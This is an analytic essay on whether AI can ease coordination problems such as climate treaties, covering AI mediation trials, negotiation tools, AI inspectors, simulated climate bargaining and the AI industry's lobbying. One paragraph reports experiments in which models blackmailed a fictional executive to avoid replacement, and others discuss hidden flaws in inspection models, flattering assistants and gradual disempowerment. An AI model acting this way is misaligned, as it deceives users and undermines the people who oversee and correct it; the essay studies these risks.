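A deeper problem is that parties lie about what they would accept. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, addresses this with the example of a developer who wants to put up an ugly building. He proposes that the neighbours form a bargaining club in which each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. Software then turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier thinks the neighbours would do best to answer honestly, because an inflated figure could prevent the deal and wouldn't increase anyone's payment if it went through.

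Suppose a developer must pay three neighbours the same price, and all three must be satisfied with it. Two would accept $8,000 and the third would accept $10,000, so the price has to be at least $10,000. But the third neighbour can enter $14,000 as their minimum, and if the developer can afford it, all three get $14,000.

Better bargaining rules can't fully overcome the problem of private information. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own limit, and it isn't clear in advance that a trade is worthwhile, no voluntary scheme can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. In George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite's 1990 model, the chance of agreement falls towards zero as more people have to consent, even when the deal would benefit the group as a whole. Neither result depends on bargaining being slow or expensive,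 so both would hold even if it were instant.

AI could get around these results only by making the parties' limits less private. An AI auditor might read a government's internal cost estimates and check whether it has stated its losses honestly, without publishing the estimates. Governments with real losses would have a reason to agree to this, and those that refused would appear to be bluffing. No climate tool has done anything like this. A government would also have to open its files to the auditor, and it could easily write misleading ones for the auditor to find.

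### Trials of AI mediation

The best-known trial used the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants write their opinions on a question. One language model drafts several statements for the group, and a second model predicts how strongly each person would endorse each one. The system picks one likely to get broad support, the participants criticise it, and the first model revises it.

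*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes an experiment, run in April and May 2023 and published in 2024, in which an AI mediated discussions among 5,734 UK residents. Their views converged more than in unmediated discussions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that about 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and that the revised statements took account of minority criticisms.

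That is a fairly narrow win, and the human mediators were other participants, not experienced diplomats. The questions were about public policy in general, so people could soften their positions without losing money.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports an objection from the scholar Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves. A more practical worry for treaties is that a system that searches for the most widely acceptable sentence might produce more wording that leaves a disagreement unresolved. Diplomats are already very good at writing such sentences. In Katowice, they couldn't agree to welcome the contents of a report, so they welcomed its "timely completion" instead.

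Later work has focused on scale. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) argues that the Habermas Machine could in principle mediate between very large numbers of people. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants would still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so their attention limits the scale. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them, which is close to what Krier has in mind.

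The largest real-world test so far may be in Bowling Green, Kentucky. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents submitted and voted on ideas for the area's future, and Google's language models sorted the results. More than half of the roughly 4,000 ideas had at least 80% support among those who voted on them. This suggests that people often agree more than they realise. But residents gave up nothing by voting for an idea, and nobody had to decide which ones to fund.

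### AI tools at the climate talks

Several AI tools have already appeared at UN negotiations:

| Tool | Intended users | What it does | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polly | Youth negotiators at COP29, 2024 | Analyses documents | Its maker's own account |
| ComplexChaos | Negotiators from nine African countries, July 2025 | Interviews people and combines their priorities | Participants' feedback |
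| NegotiateAI | Small delegations at the plastics talks, August 2025 | Compares positions and tracks drafts | No measured effect on the talks |
| NegotiateCOP | Small delegations at COP30, 2025 | Compares positions and finds "red lines" | A prototype in November 2025 |
| Macaozinho | Delegations and the public at COP30 | Answers questions from UN documents in over 50 languages | Praise from negotiators |
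| ClimateAction-AI | African negotiators | Finds leverage points and drafts interventions | None published |

The ComplexChaos trial in Bonn has the most quantitative results. According to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025), 91% of participants said they found insights they would otherwise have missed, their empathy rose by 35%, and the time they spent on coordination fell by 60%. The people who run the company wrote the article, and they don't say how many negotiators there were or how they measured empathy. The countries were also preparing their positions together, so no opponents took part.

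Most of the other tools help small delegations with reading. *Negotiate more effectively with AI*, from the German development agency GIZ, explains that two experts from a poor country may have to cover documents that dozens of people handle in a larger delegation. GIZ made NegotiateAI for the negotiations on a plastics treaty. It then helped three German ministries build the climate version, which is free and needs no registration, according to BMZ's *Small delegations, big impact*. Delgado (2025), *Use of artificial intelligence both praised and criticized at COP30 climate talks*, reports that Johannes Jacob, who designed the prototype, told the Associated Press it was "leveling the playing field". Youth negotiators used Polly in a similar way, according to GainForest's *Supporting Youth Negotiators at COPs*.

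The AI chatbot Macaozinho is part of a partnership between the UN Development Programme and Brazil's foreign ministry to support the country's COP30 presidency. In COP30's *Meet Macaozinho, an AI chatbot specialising in global climate change*, the chair of the African negotiating group says its performance in Swahili impressed him.

This help is worth having, because a country can't defend its interests in a text it doesn't understand. But the delegations with the least time to read weren't the ones blocking agreement. The August 2025 plastics talks ended without a treaty, largely because oil and petrochemical producers refused limits on plastic production. At COP30 the parties reached no consensus on fossil fuels. The AI initiative that drew the most attention at COP31 was a pledge to make AI itself more sustainable, not to help settle these disputes. It had 80 endorsements and 271 commitments,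 according to allAfrica's *COP31 Enters Decisive Week As Climate Talks Face Political Test* (2026).

These trials show that AI can save time and help people with little to lose find common ground. None of them tested whether AI mediation could bring an oil exporter to agreement with the countries that want it to sell less oil. Saudi negotiators can use NegotiateCOP, but nobody has published evidence that it changed the position of any party with large assets at stake.

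### Fear of cheating

Climate monitors look from outside, with satellites and aircraft, or rely on what governments report. An AI inspector, like the auditor in Forethought's proposals, could examine what happens inside a facility. To protect secrets, it could read a laboratory's files on a sealed computer and output only "yes" or "no" to an agreed question, such as whether the laboratory is making a banned weapon. The parties would then wipe the computer so that the AI, unlike a human inspector, would retain nothing it had read.

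This does seem to be a difference in kind. The climate record is poor evidence against it, because most climate monitoring doesn't require anyone to reveal military secrets, and UNEP's methane alerts went unanswered for other reasons. A confidential inspector could remove the main obstacle to agreements that states would sign if they could check on each other.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. Twenty of them are enough to pick out one site among about a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), so the parties would have to limit the questions. The inspected side could also keep incriminating work out of the files, so inspectors would still need satellites, customs records and visits to look for undeclared sites.

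In a discouraging precedent from arms control, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked from 1996 to 2002 on instruments that could confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium while showing the inspector only a red or green light. They never put the instruments into use. AI could answer far more complicated questions, but that would help only if governments wanted the answers.

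AI systems might also inspect one another, which would matter if governments wanted to limit how their rivals used AI. At present, access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, isn't enough to predict what it will do. One side's engineers could hide a flaw in an inspection system that both sides had trained. More capable systems might get better at both finding and hiding such flaws.

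### Who pays and who starts with the right

An AI system could estimate side payments more precisely than DICE or RICE can, an incremental improvement. Krier makes the more ambitious claim that AI agents could represent people who are too scattered to bargain. In one of his examples, the agents of 10,000 residents detect a factory's plan to increase emissions and form a coalition "in a nanosecond" to name their price.

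Suppose a factory's smoke costs each of a million people $30 a year, or $30 million in total, and filters would cost the factory $10 million a year. Nobody will spend a week organising a campaign to save $30. But if their AI agents can organise it for a few cents each, these people could offer the factory $12 million a year, or $12 each, and everyone would be better off.

But each resident would do better still by staying out, keeping the $12 and breathing the same clean air. Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson showed in 2000 that this kind of free riding can defeat a bargain even if bargaining costs nothing. Negotiation is also free in Barrett's model treaty, and only three countries sign. So Krier is too optimistic when he writes that agents would solve the collective action problem instantly. Agents could, however, write conditional contracts, in which each person pays only if, say, 95% of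 the others do. That would help where people believed the group would let the deal fail if too many held out.

The residents have to pay the factory only because it starts with the right to pollute. If they had a right to clean air, the factory would install the filters itself, because they cost $10 million and it would otherwise owe the residents $30 million. The air would be just as clean, and the residents would be $12 million richer. But if the factory has the right to pollute and the residents are poor and can spare only $5 each, they can't cover the cost of the filters. The smoke then stays in the air, even though the filters are worth three times what they cost.

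Krier recognises this and calls the first allocation of rights a constitutional choice. He would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and let democratic politics change them, with agents helping citizens to deliberate. He also proposes public "agent vouchers", like school vouchers, to help poorer citizens pay for a capable agent.

This is a reasonable answer within a democracy. But no parliament can change the rights between countries, and in practice each country starts out free to emit. The Marshall Islands would have to pay the world's power stations to stop emitting. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states have a legal duty to protect the climate and may owe compensation if they breach it, but its opinion isn't binding. Krier also accepts that some things shouldn't have a price. His examples are catastrophes such as engineered pandemics,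 but people who stand to lose their country might say the same of that loss.

Agents would have even more trouble representing people who aren't born yet. The World Economic Forum article mentions work on models that simulate the interests of future generations. Agents could use such a model to make claims on their behalf, but future generations still couldn't offer money or withhold votes.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

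Acemoglu argues that whoever holds power can break a promise later. Krier calls this a "tricky challenge" and offers two answers. If agents negotiate in the open, everyone can see the agreed price, which makes it politically damaging to take something without paying. Governments could also automate their own audits, spending checks and corruption investigations, which would make power harder to abuse.

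Both could work in a country with voters and courts that care about the findings. They work much less well against someone who doesn't mind having their actions exposed. The United States publicly listed the penalties it might impose on supporters of the shipping framework and withdrew just as publicly from the energy partnerships. An audit can't lead to punishment for a ruler who controls the people who would act on it. Krier himself insists that agents need a state to enforce their contracts, but governments have no state above them.

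Escrow is more promising. The government promised the coal company $1 billion a year, or $20 billion in total, but the company expected to receive only $7.9 billion because a later government might stop paying. Suppose the government instead puts $12 billion into a foreign account that releases $600 million a year for as long as the plant stays shut. Ignoring interest, the company expects to receive more than the $10 billion it would lose by closing the plant, and the public doesn't have to worry about the plant reopening.

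In 2009 Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt proposed that countries joining a climate treaty pay a deposit that they would lose if they broke their promises. No climate treaty has tried this, and a lack of software is not the reason. An ordinary bank could manage the deposit when compliance is easy to check, such as whether a power station is running. An AI adjudicator would add most where compliance is hard to judge, for instance when a country has promised its best efforts to stop illegal logging. In either case, the state where the money is held can seize it. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

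### What RICE-N leaves out

*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) introduced RICE-N, a simulation of climate bargaining between AI agents that each run a fictional region of the world. Through trial and error, the agents learn to maximise their own region's long-run welfare from consumption. Every five simulated years, each region makes every other region an offer that sets a minimum emissions cut for each of the two. The regions accept or reject the offers they receive, then choose their policies and trade, and they can charge tariffs. If all 198 parties to the climate convention bargained this way, they would make 39,006 offers in a round, which only software could manage.

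Zhang and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times with these negotiations and 100 times without. On average the world warmed less with them.

But in the basic version, an agent that has accepted a deal can't break it, because the software removes the option of cutting emissions by less than agreed. So the simulation assumes away the commitment problem. Zhang and colleagues say that agreements without an enforcer would be more realistic, and suggest that the agents could learn to punish violators with tariffs.

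*AI4GCC-Team -- Below Sea Level* (2023), an entry in a competition based on RICE-N, describes a climate club whose members charge tariffs on less ambitious regions. A version that allowed a form of defection gave the best balance between warming and economic output, but the original club limited warming more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that one-to-one bargaining and a club lead the same simulated economy to materially different outcomes. That makes RICE-N useful for comparing negotiating rules before anyone tries them. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026) builds on RICE-N's stages and includes a test in which one country does less than the rest.

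RICE-N also treats each region as a single decision-maker, so it doesn't represent pressures such as a coal company lobbying its own government. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler et al., 2023) proposes adding social factors and groups other than governments to the simulation. Without them, it can show how rational countries might bargain, but not whether a deal would survive the domestic conflicts that have shaped climate policy.

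### Could AI systems enforce a deal between states?

Much more advanced AI might enforce agreements between governments, which now lack an enforcer. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell have argued that two states can nearly always find a settlement both would prefer to war. States fight anyway, partly because they hide their real strength and partly because a state that disarms can't trust the other to keep the deal. Rival states might instead hand control of some of their weapons to an AI system that follows agreed rules. They could train it together and hold its weights jointly, so that neither could change it alone.

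The system wouldn't have to be perfectly trustworthy. Suppose that a war would destroy 30% of what each side has, and that each sees a 10% chance that the other has secretly corrupted the shared system and will take everything. Signing then carries an expected loss of 10%, less than the loss from war, so both should sign. If they put the chance of corruption at 40%, they shouldn't sign. Small early agreements could lower that estimate and lead to bigger ones. Leaders might also find it easier to trust such a system if AI already ran much of their economy and armed forces.

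If it worked, this would be different in kind from anything in climate policy, where hardly any tool has held power over the parties. But the argument holds only if having no deal would be terrible for everyone who has to sign. An oil exporter that rejects a climate deal goes on selling oil rather than facing a war.

A race to build powerful AI could resemble either situation. If the leaders feared a war or a disaster, they might all want an enforcer, but a country or company that expected to win safely would have less reason to accept one. Fast progress could also lead a state that is falling behind to attack before the system is ready.

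Even a successful settlement would tend to favour whoever held power when it was signed. If the AI systems were loyal to leaders personally, the leaders could agree to divide things among themselves at their citizens' expense, and the enforcer would make that very hard to undo.

### The power to block

Nobody has to use a coordination tool, and a government that benefits from the lack of a deal can withhold its real position from an AI mediator or lie about it. Krier suggests charging people who hold out for absurd prices a fee that rises with the price they claim, and making any coalition that vetoes a project compensate everyone who loses by the veto. These are good rules for a city that can tax its residents, but at the COP the countries that would have to pay could block them.

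The tools also serve the interests of whoever uses them. Obadia hopes that AI agents will be our "faithful representatives", but an agent that faithfully represented an oil ministry would look for ways to keep selling oil. Krier compares agents to phones, where a billionaire's is no better than yours, but agents have to negotiate against each other. When Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had AI agents bargain over consumer goods in 2025, the agents running on stronger models got better deals. Vouchers would give everyone an agent without making the agents equal. UN Today warns that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor delegations unless the poorer ones get access and training.

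Some existing tools are built to help one side. AGNES describes its *ClimateAction-AI* as "Africa-first" and as a way to find leverage points for African negotiators. That seems fair, given how outnumbered those negotiators are, but an oil exporter could build the same kind of tool for its own.

Tools that make coordination easier also help blockers organise. A lone objector at the COP risks being overruled, as Bolivia was in 2010, so it needs allies. At the IMO, a change of four votes would have defeated the motion to postpone the shipping framework. A system that can search millions of packages for one that everybody will sign can also search for the few votes that would be cheapest to buy. Krier warns of a version of this, saying that his agents could enable "digital NIMBYism at unprecedented scale", but he treats it as a design problem.

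Blockers could also delay the talks by flooding them with documents. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to make searching and contracting easier but to create congestion, and they consider the overall effect on welfare an open question. If writing 500 pages of objections takes no effort, every delegation can submit that many. Other delegations' software can summarise them, but a minister still has to decide which objections are serious.

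AI tools might do more good by helping willing countries go ahead without those that block agreement. Around 80 countries joined the electrification pledge at COP31 without needing other countries' consent. An AI system could look for a group large enough to make staying out costly, as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules did, and work out payments that would keep its members together. Climate negotiators have had very little help of this kind. The group wouldn't need the oil exporters' cooperation, but its members would have to withstand threats like those the United States made over shipping.

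## Whether AI interests would become as entrenched as fossil fuel interests

Better coordination tools may arrive only after the companies and governments that profit from AI are strong enough to block limits on it. "Entrenched AI" could mean that companies and investors have a lot of money at stake, as oil companies do, or that people and governments depend on AI services, as drivers depend on petrol. It could also mean that AI agents hold resources or pursue goals of their own, which has no equivalent in the oil industry. In late 2026 there is plenty of evidence that companies and investors have money at stake, some evidence that people and governments depend on AI, and very little evidence that AI agents have power of their own.

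### How much money is at stake

*AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) estimates that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will make more than $720 billion of capital investments in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2024. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total for five companies at up to $828 billion. Five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Investment in all fossil fuels is still larger, at an expected $1.2 trillion in 2026 (S&P Global, 2026).

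Yearly investment overstates how much AI companies have to protect, because their equipment doesn't last long. Suppose that chips last five years and fossil fuel equipment lasts thirty, that investment stays at today's level, and that everything loses value evenly over its life. The equipment in use at any time would then be worth about half of what its owners invested over one lifetime:

AI: $720 billion × 5 ÷ 2 = $1.8 trillion

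Fossil fuels: $1.2 trillion × 30 ÷ 2 = $18 trillion

By this rough measure, fossil fuel owners have ten times as much to lose. But most of an AI company's value comes from the profits investors expect later. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), although the whole American AI market had revenue of only about $41 billion in 2025. Revenue has grown quickly since and may already have passed $100 billion in 2026. These valuations depend on continued growth, which gives shareholders a strong reason to oppose anything that would slow it. This dependence also makes their position fragile, since a stock market crash could wipe out much of the wealth they are defending.

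### Political spending

Comparisons of AI and fossil fuel lobbying often count different things for each industry. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and Jonas's *Oil and gas lobbying reached $38 million in early 2025* (2025) reports that oil and gas companies spent $153 million in 2024. These totals are not directly comparable, though they look close, because the AI total includes organizations outside the AI industry, such as hospitals that lobby about AI in medicine, whereas the oil and gas total covers a single industry. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts 3,570 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, enough to rank ahead of energy, and warns of the same problem.

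Comparing companies' total spending on federal lobbying is fairer. The first-quarter AI figure below is the total for the five companies listed in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The election figures for oil and gas come from Skeptical Science's *The fossil fuel industry spent $219 million*, and those for AI from the Campaign Legal Center.

| | AI | Oil and gas |
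|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying in one quarter | $17 million (five companies, early 2026) | $38 million (US industry, early 2025) |
| Money for outside election groups | Over $180 million (2026 elections) | $151 million (2024 elections) |

The comparison is imperfect. Meta, which accounts for $7.1 million of the $17 million, also lobbies about social media. The AI election money includes gifts to groups that don't disclose their donors, and such gifts are hard to count for any industry. Still, AI donors now give about as much to election groups as the oil and gas industry does, and AI companies' lobbying is growing quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

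AI donors got little for their money in the November 2026 elections. They gave much of it to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that these groups spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, and that most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light national rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In South Carolina, groups linked to the network spent $4.8 million on a Senate candidate who lost. Her opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general election races. Sledge's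 sources think the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

The AI industry is also more divided than the oil industry. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, has significant backing from Anthropic. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, and the company has given millions to a related non-profit on condition that the money isn't spent on elections. In a New York primary in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In US climate lobbying, by contrast, industries that produce or use fossil fuels outspent their opponents by about ten to one.

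### What companies did about particular bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models plan how to prevent catastrophic harm and could have made them liable for it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that Anthropic endorsed. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

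Overriding state AI laws was a dominant subject of lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). The House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on most state AI rules as part of the Republican tax and spending bill. Several of the largest technology companies supported a ban, but Anthropic's chief executive argued against it in the *New York Times*. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

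The AI industry was strong enough to weaken Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, but not to stop it. New York's legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and before signing it in December, the governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result.

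Companies sometimes support rules because the cost would fall on someone else. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Microsoft, which buys the chips, supported it, while Nvidia, which sells them, opposed it. Congress left it out of the 2025 defence bill. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would burden smaller competitors. The laws Anthropic supported apply mainly to large developers, including itself, which counts against this accusation. But they mostly require disclosures that several of these companies already made voluntarily. No leading AI company has yet had to choose whether to support a law that would stop it from selling its best model.

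### People and governments that depend on AI

OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Some had grown attached to a particular version, and when the company replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested so strongly that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. It withdrew the model again in February 2026. The protest only delayed the company's decision, and users could easily switch to another model.

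Governments may find AI harder to give up than fossil fuels. In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a "tech-industrial complex" of companies, investors and agencies, which the American government considers critical to its military dominance. China's government is also putting vast resources into AI, partly for military purposes.

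AI is also creating new fossil fuel interests. According to Carbon Brief's *AI boom means US is now 'investing more' in fossil-fuel power*, data centres will account for half of the growth in American electricity demand between 2026 and 2030, and this is encouraging companies to build gas power plants. Worldwide orders for such plants reached a 25-year high in 2025. The chips will need replacing within a few years, but the plants could run for decades, and their owners will want to keep selling electricity.

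People who depend on an industry's product can dislike the industry and still punish a government that makes the product expensive. France suspended a planned fuel tax increase in 2018 after weeks of protests, though few of the protesters were defending oil companies. In the November elections, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but those who oppose a data centre in their town might object just as strongly to losing the services it runs.

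### AI agents with resources of their own

No country lets an AI system own property in its own right, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. Software can control money in practice, but when fans of a chatbot called Truth Terminal sent it cryptocurrency in 2024, at one point worth millions of dollars, its human creator kept control of the account.

In tests, AI models have also acted to preserve themselves. In experiments Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace them. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals. This is evidence that such behaviour is possible, but not that any AI system has built up political power.

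In *How to Count AIs* (2026), lawyers propose "A-corps", legal entities through which AI agents would hold assets and answer for the harm they do. The paper responds to the objection that A-corps would speed up humanity's loss of power by arguing that the returns from automation have to go somewhere and that people would still be able to vote and regulate AI. But oil companies also face voters and regulators, and have often used their wealth to influence both. A-corps could do the same, though for now this kind of entrenchment is mostly a prediction.

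### Gradual disempowerment

AI wouldn't need to own anything or seek power for people to lose control of their institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Companies and states now serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI gets better and cheaper than people at this work, and competition pushes companies and states to use it.
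3. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, who can no longer put pressure on it by going on strike.
4. AI also produces more of the culture that shapes what people want, and may make it harder for them to organise.
5. Each change reinforces the others, since weaker citizens can't make the state protect their income.

Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough, because the designers work for the same institutions.

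Oil states offer a partial test of the third step, because their governments can also raise money without taxing workers much. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, after following individual countries over time and finding that an increase in oil income didn't generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions may survive the change if they are in place first.

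In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, Tom Davidson argues that somebody will own the AI systems, so the income workers lose will go to human shareholders. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could copy them so cheaply that competition would push the wages down, and governments could tax whatever was left. He therefore expects a few people to become extremely powerful, rather than everyone to lose power. The richest tenth of Americans own about 90% of the shares held by US households, so most people would get little of this income unless governments redistributed it.

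Davidson also doubts that the people in charge would let themselves lose control. A few dozen people run the leading companies and governments. If their AI systems were truthful, they would get a warning and could agree to stop. The danger would also develop slowly enough for them to respond. But formal power can become ceremonial, as the British monarch's has. Climate change also developed slowly, and the extra time didn't help much while the owners of oil and coal were growing stronger.

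He describes a version of the danger that he finds more convincing than he expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several countries. They sell assistants that flatter people and play down long-term risks, because that is what customers prefer. People who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority. The parties might then never want an agreement, however good their negotiating software was.

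Jedlička objects that these gradual scenarios leave out backlash. Societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise, which can redirect or stop a technology. The votes against data centres support him, but so far the backlash has affected where companies build much more than what they build.

Davidson and Kulveit et al. disagree about who would end up with the power, but agree that ordinary citizens could lose most of theirs. The few people left in charge might then find it easy to reach a deal, but they would have little reason to protect anyone else's interests.

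### Why limits on AI may be easier than limits on oil

If the people who control advanced AI are right about its dangers, a disaster would harm them too. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, notes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk but keep building it, and asks what stops them from agreeing to pause. Because they are rich, clever and well connected, she thinks they could probably persuade the other people they would need, including the leader of China, and work out how to police a deal. She doesn't feel that they are trying as hard as they could.

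Some invented numbers show why she could be right. Suppose that four company leaders each value their future at 100 and would gain 8 by racing instead of pausing. Each company that races adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which all four lose everything. A leader who pauses alone gives up 8 to avoid an expected loss of 2.5, so nobody pauses alone. If all four pause, each gives up 8 and avoids an expected loss of 10. Nobody has a reason to leave this deal, because the other three would then avoid only 7.5 by continuing to pause, less than the 8 they each give up, so they would start racing again.

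Suppose one of the four leaders thinks the danger is a tenth as large. By that estimate, a joint pause would mean giving up 8 to avoid a loss of only 1, so the leader refuses, and the deal fails because three companies aren't enough. Here, unlike at the climate talks, a better forecast could make agreement possible by persuading that leader that they are in danger too. Saudi Arabia would gain much less from a more accurate climate model.

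Grace's argument leaves out some obstacles. American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to limit what they produce. The four leaders also answer to investors, and Meta and the Chinese developers would have to join. But if she is right that the leaders could arrange a pause by seriously trying, they don't need much better tools to do it, but they lack the will, as many governments have in the climate talks.

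A deal on AI would be easier to enforce because advanced chips come from so few suppliers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Fossil fuels, by contrast, come from thousands of companies. But a small group can also organise against a law more easily, as coal companies have shown.

AI capacity also shrinks quickly if nobody replaces old chips. If chips last five years, a fifth of them wear out each year. A coal plant can run for forty years, so only a fortieth retire each year. If a government stopped the sale of new AI chips, capacity would fall at that rate by more than half within three years, and the government wouldn't have to close anything or buy anyone out. However, trained models don't wear out, and better software could get more from the remaining chips.

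Companies could also change an AI product in many cases instead of withdrawing it. A developer that has to add safeguards or drop a dangerous capability can still sell the rest, much as DuPont could sell a replacement for CFCs. A coal mine can't sell carbon-free coal. Companies would find it harder to adapt to a limit on how capable AI can be, because the leading ones compete on capability.

### Why limits on AI may be harder than limits on oil

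AI interests are growing much faster than oil interests did. The IEA expected the largest technology companies to invest 75% more in 2026 than in 2025. IMO members approved the draft shipping framework in April 2025, and the earliest they could now vote on adoption is October 2027. At 75% a year, AI investment would quadruple in those 30 months. Growth that fast may not last, but AI companies could still become far more powerful while negotiators are trying to regulate them.

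Military rivalry is also a bigger obstacle to limiting AI than to cutting emissions. A government might expect its neighbours to conquer it if it limits AI, but it doesn't expect that from burning less coal. Even in the climate talks, the United States got emissions from multilateral military operations left out of the national totals under the Kyoto Protocol. The United States and the Soviet Union did limit their nuclear missiles during the Cold War, but by then each could already destroy the other, so a few more missiles made little difference. Governments that expect a lead in AI to be decisive will find that lead harder to give up.

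The danger from AI is also harder to measure than warming. Scientists can compare an old climate projection with the temperatures that followed, and governments could agree on a 2°C limit because they all measure temperature in the same way. Nobody has a similar unit for the chance that an AI system will escape human control, and a system that has behaved well for years could still be dangerous. A treaty could limit computing power instead, which inspectors can measure much as they measure tonnes of coal. But developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power, so governments would need to tighten the limit often.

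The companies that an AI treaty would regulate also make many of the tools that could help negotiate it. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, and any strict limit on advanced AI would apply to Google. Forethought's proposals rely on AI systems secure enough for every party to trust with its secrets. A government might reasonably hesitate to tell an American company's model what it would accept in a treaty on American AI. The parties could use open models, which their own engineers can inspect, or run models from rival countries side by side and look into any differences. Neither would fully solve the problem, because engineers still can't reliably find a flaw that someone has hidden in a model.

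No oil company had this kind of control over climate science. Exxon had good models of its own, but universities and governments had others, so it couldn't keep the results from the public.

### Signs that entrenchment is rising or falling

| What to watch | Sign that it is rising | Sign that it is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Legislators drop popular rules after the industry threatens to spend against them | A costly rule passes over the main companies' objections and survives |
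| Company positions | Companies support only rules they already follow | A leading company supports a limit that would cost it its lead |
| Government dependence | An agency can't work without one company's AI | Agencies regularly test other suppliers and working without AI |
| Public revenue | Taxes on a few AI companies replace taxes on wages | Revenue comes from many sources |
| Investment | Companies sign contracts for power that run for decades | Companies let old chips retire without replacing them |
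| AI agents | A country lets AI systems own assets without a human owner | Courts hold named people responsible for what agents own and do |

By these signs, the evidence from late 2026 is mixed. The industry got New York's AI law weakened but failed to get Congress to ban state AI laws. Most of the Republicans its super PACs backed in close races lost. Investment is still rising fast.

Lobbying totals alone are a poor guide to how entrenched an industry is. Energy companies won many favours from the second Trump administration, and the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Energy Sector Has Spent Hundreds of Millions of Dollars on Lobbying* (2025) quotes critics who say the administration's friendliness lets the fossil fuel industry spend less on lobbying. Leading the Future ended the 2026 elections with just over $20 million, down from about $100 million at its launch, and OpenAI's chief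 executive, Sam Altman, has said that AI money in politics clearly isn't working. If the AI industry spends less on the next elections, that could mean either that it has lost influence or that it no longer needs to pay for it.
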